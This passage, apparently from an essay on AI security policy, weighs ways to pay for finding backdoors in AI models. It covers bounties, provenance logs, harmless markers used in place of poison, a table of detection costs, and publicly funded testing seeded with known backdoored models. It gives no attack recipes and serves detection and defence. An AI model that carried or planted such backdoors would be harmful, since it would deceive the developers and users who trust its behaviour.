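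Provenance records can help here, because a programme could pay only for models or data that a public log shows existed before it announced the reward. This would work for a one-off search, but an attacker could prepare for a permanent programme years ahead. A developer can largely avoid the problem by rewarding people who use a harmless marker, instead of a backdoor, to show how poison could get into its training data. The finder then has no reason to plant anything dangerous, and the developer can confirm the report by looking for the marker.

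### Paying for clean results

A bounty pays nothing to someone who checks 1,000 models and finds no backdoors, so the reward for finding one also has to cover the cost of unsuccessful searches. The table uses the detection costs from earlier, with $300 to investigate each false alarm, and leaves out the cost of clean reference models.

| Method | Cost per model | Cost per find if 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor | Cost per find if 1 in 100,000 does |
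|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs with the original model | $1.34 | $1,400 | $137,000 |
| Searching for a trigger without it | $139 to $309 | $144,000 to $320,000 | $14 million to $32 million |

A $5,000 bounty would be worth pursuing only for fine-tuned models with a known original, and only if backdoors were fairly common. A bounty wouldn't reveal how common they are, because people who find nothing have no reason to publish their results.

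Publicly funded testing pays for the search whether or not it finds a backdoor. Comparing 1,000 fine-tuned models with their originals would cost about $1,340 at the rates in the table. If the test found no backdoors, and it detects strangers' backdoors as well as it did those in Bulut's experiments, the true rate would probably be below about 0.3%. That information would help every developer, hub and insurer, but no single one gains enough to have an obvious reason to pay for the test and publish the results. Governments already fund related work. The UK's AI Security Institute helped run the 250-document study, and in the US government's TrojAI programme, NIST scored detectors on models that it had kept secret from the teams.

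Testers who get paid whether or not they find a backdoor may not look very hard, though. The agency could secretly add some models with known backdoors to each batch and pay a bonus for every one that the testers catch. This would reward careful work and measure the test's recall. The measurement wouldn't cover kinds of backdoor that the agency hadn't thought to include.
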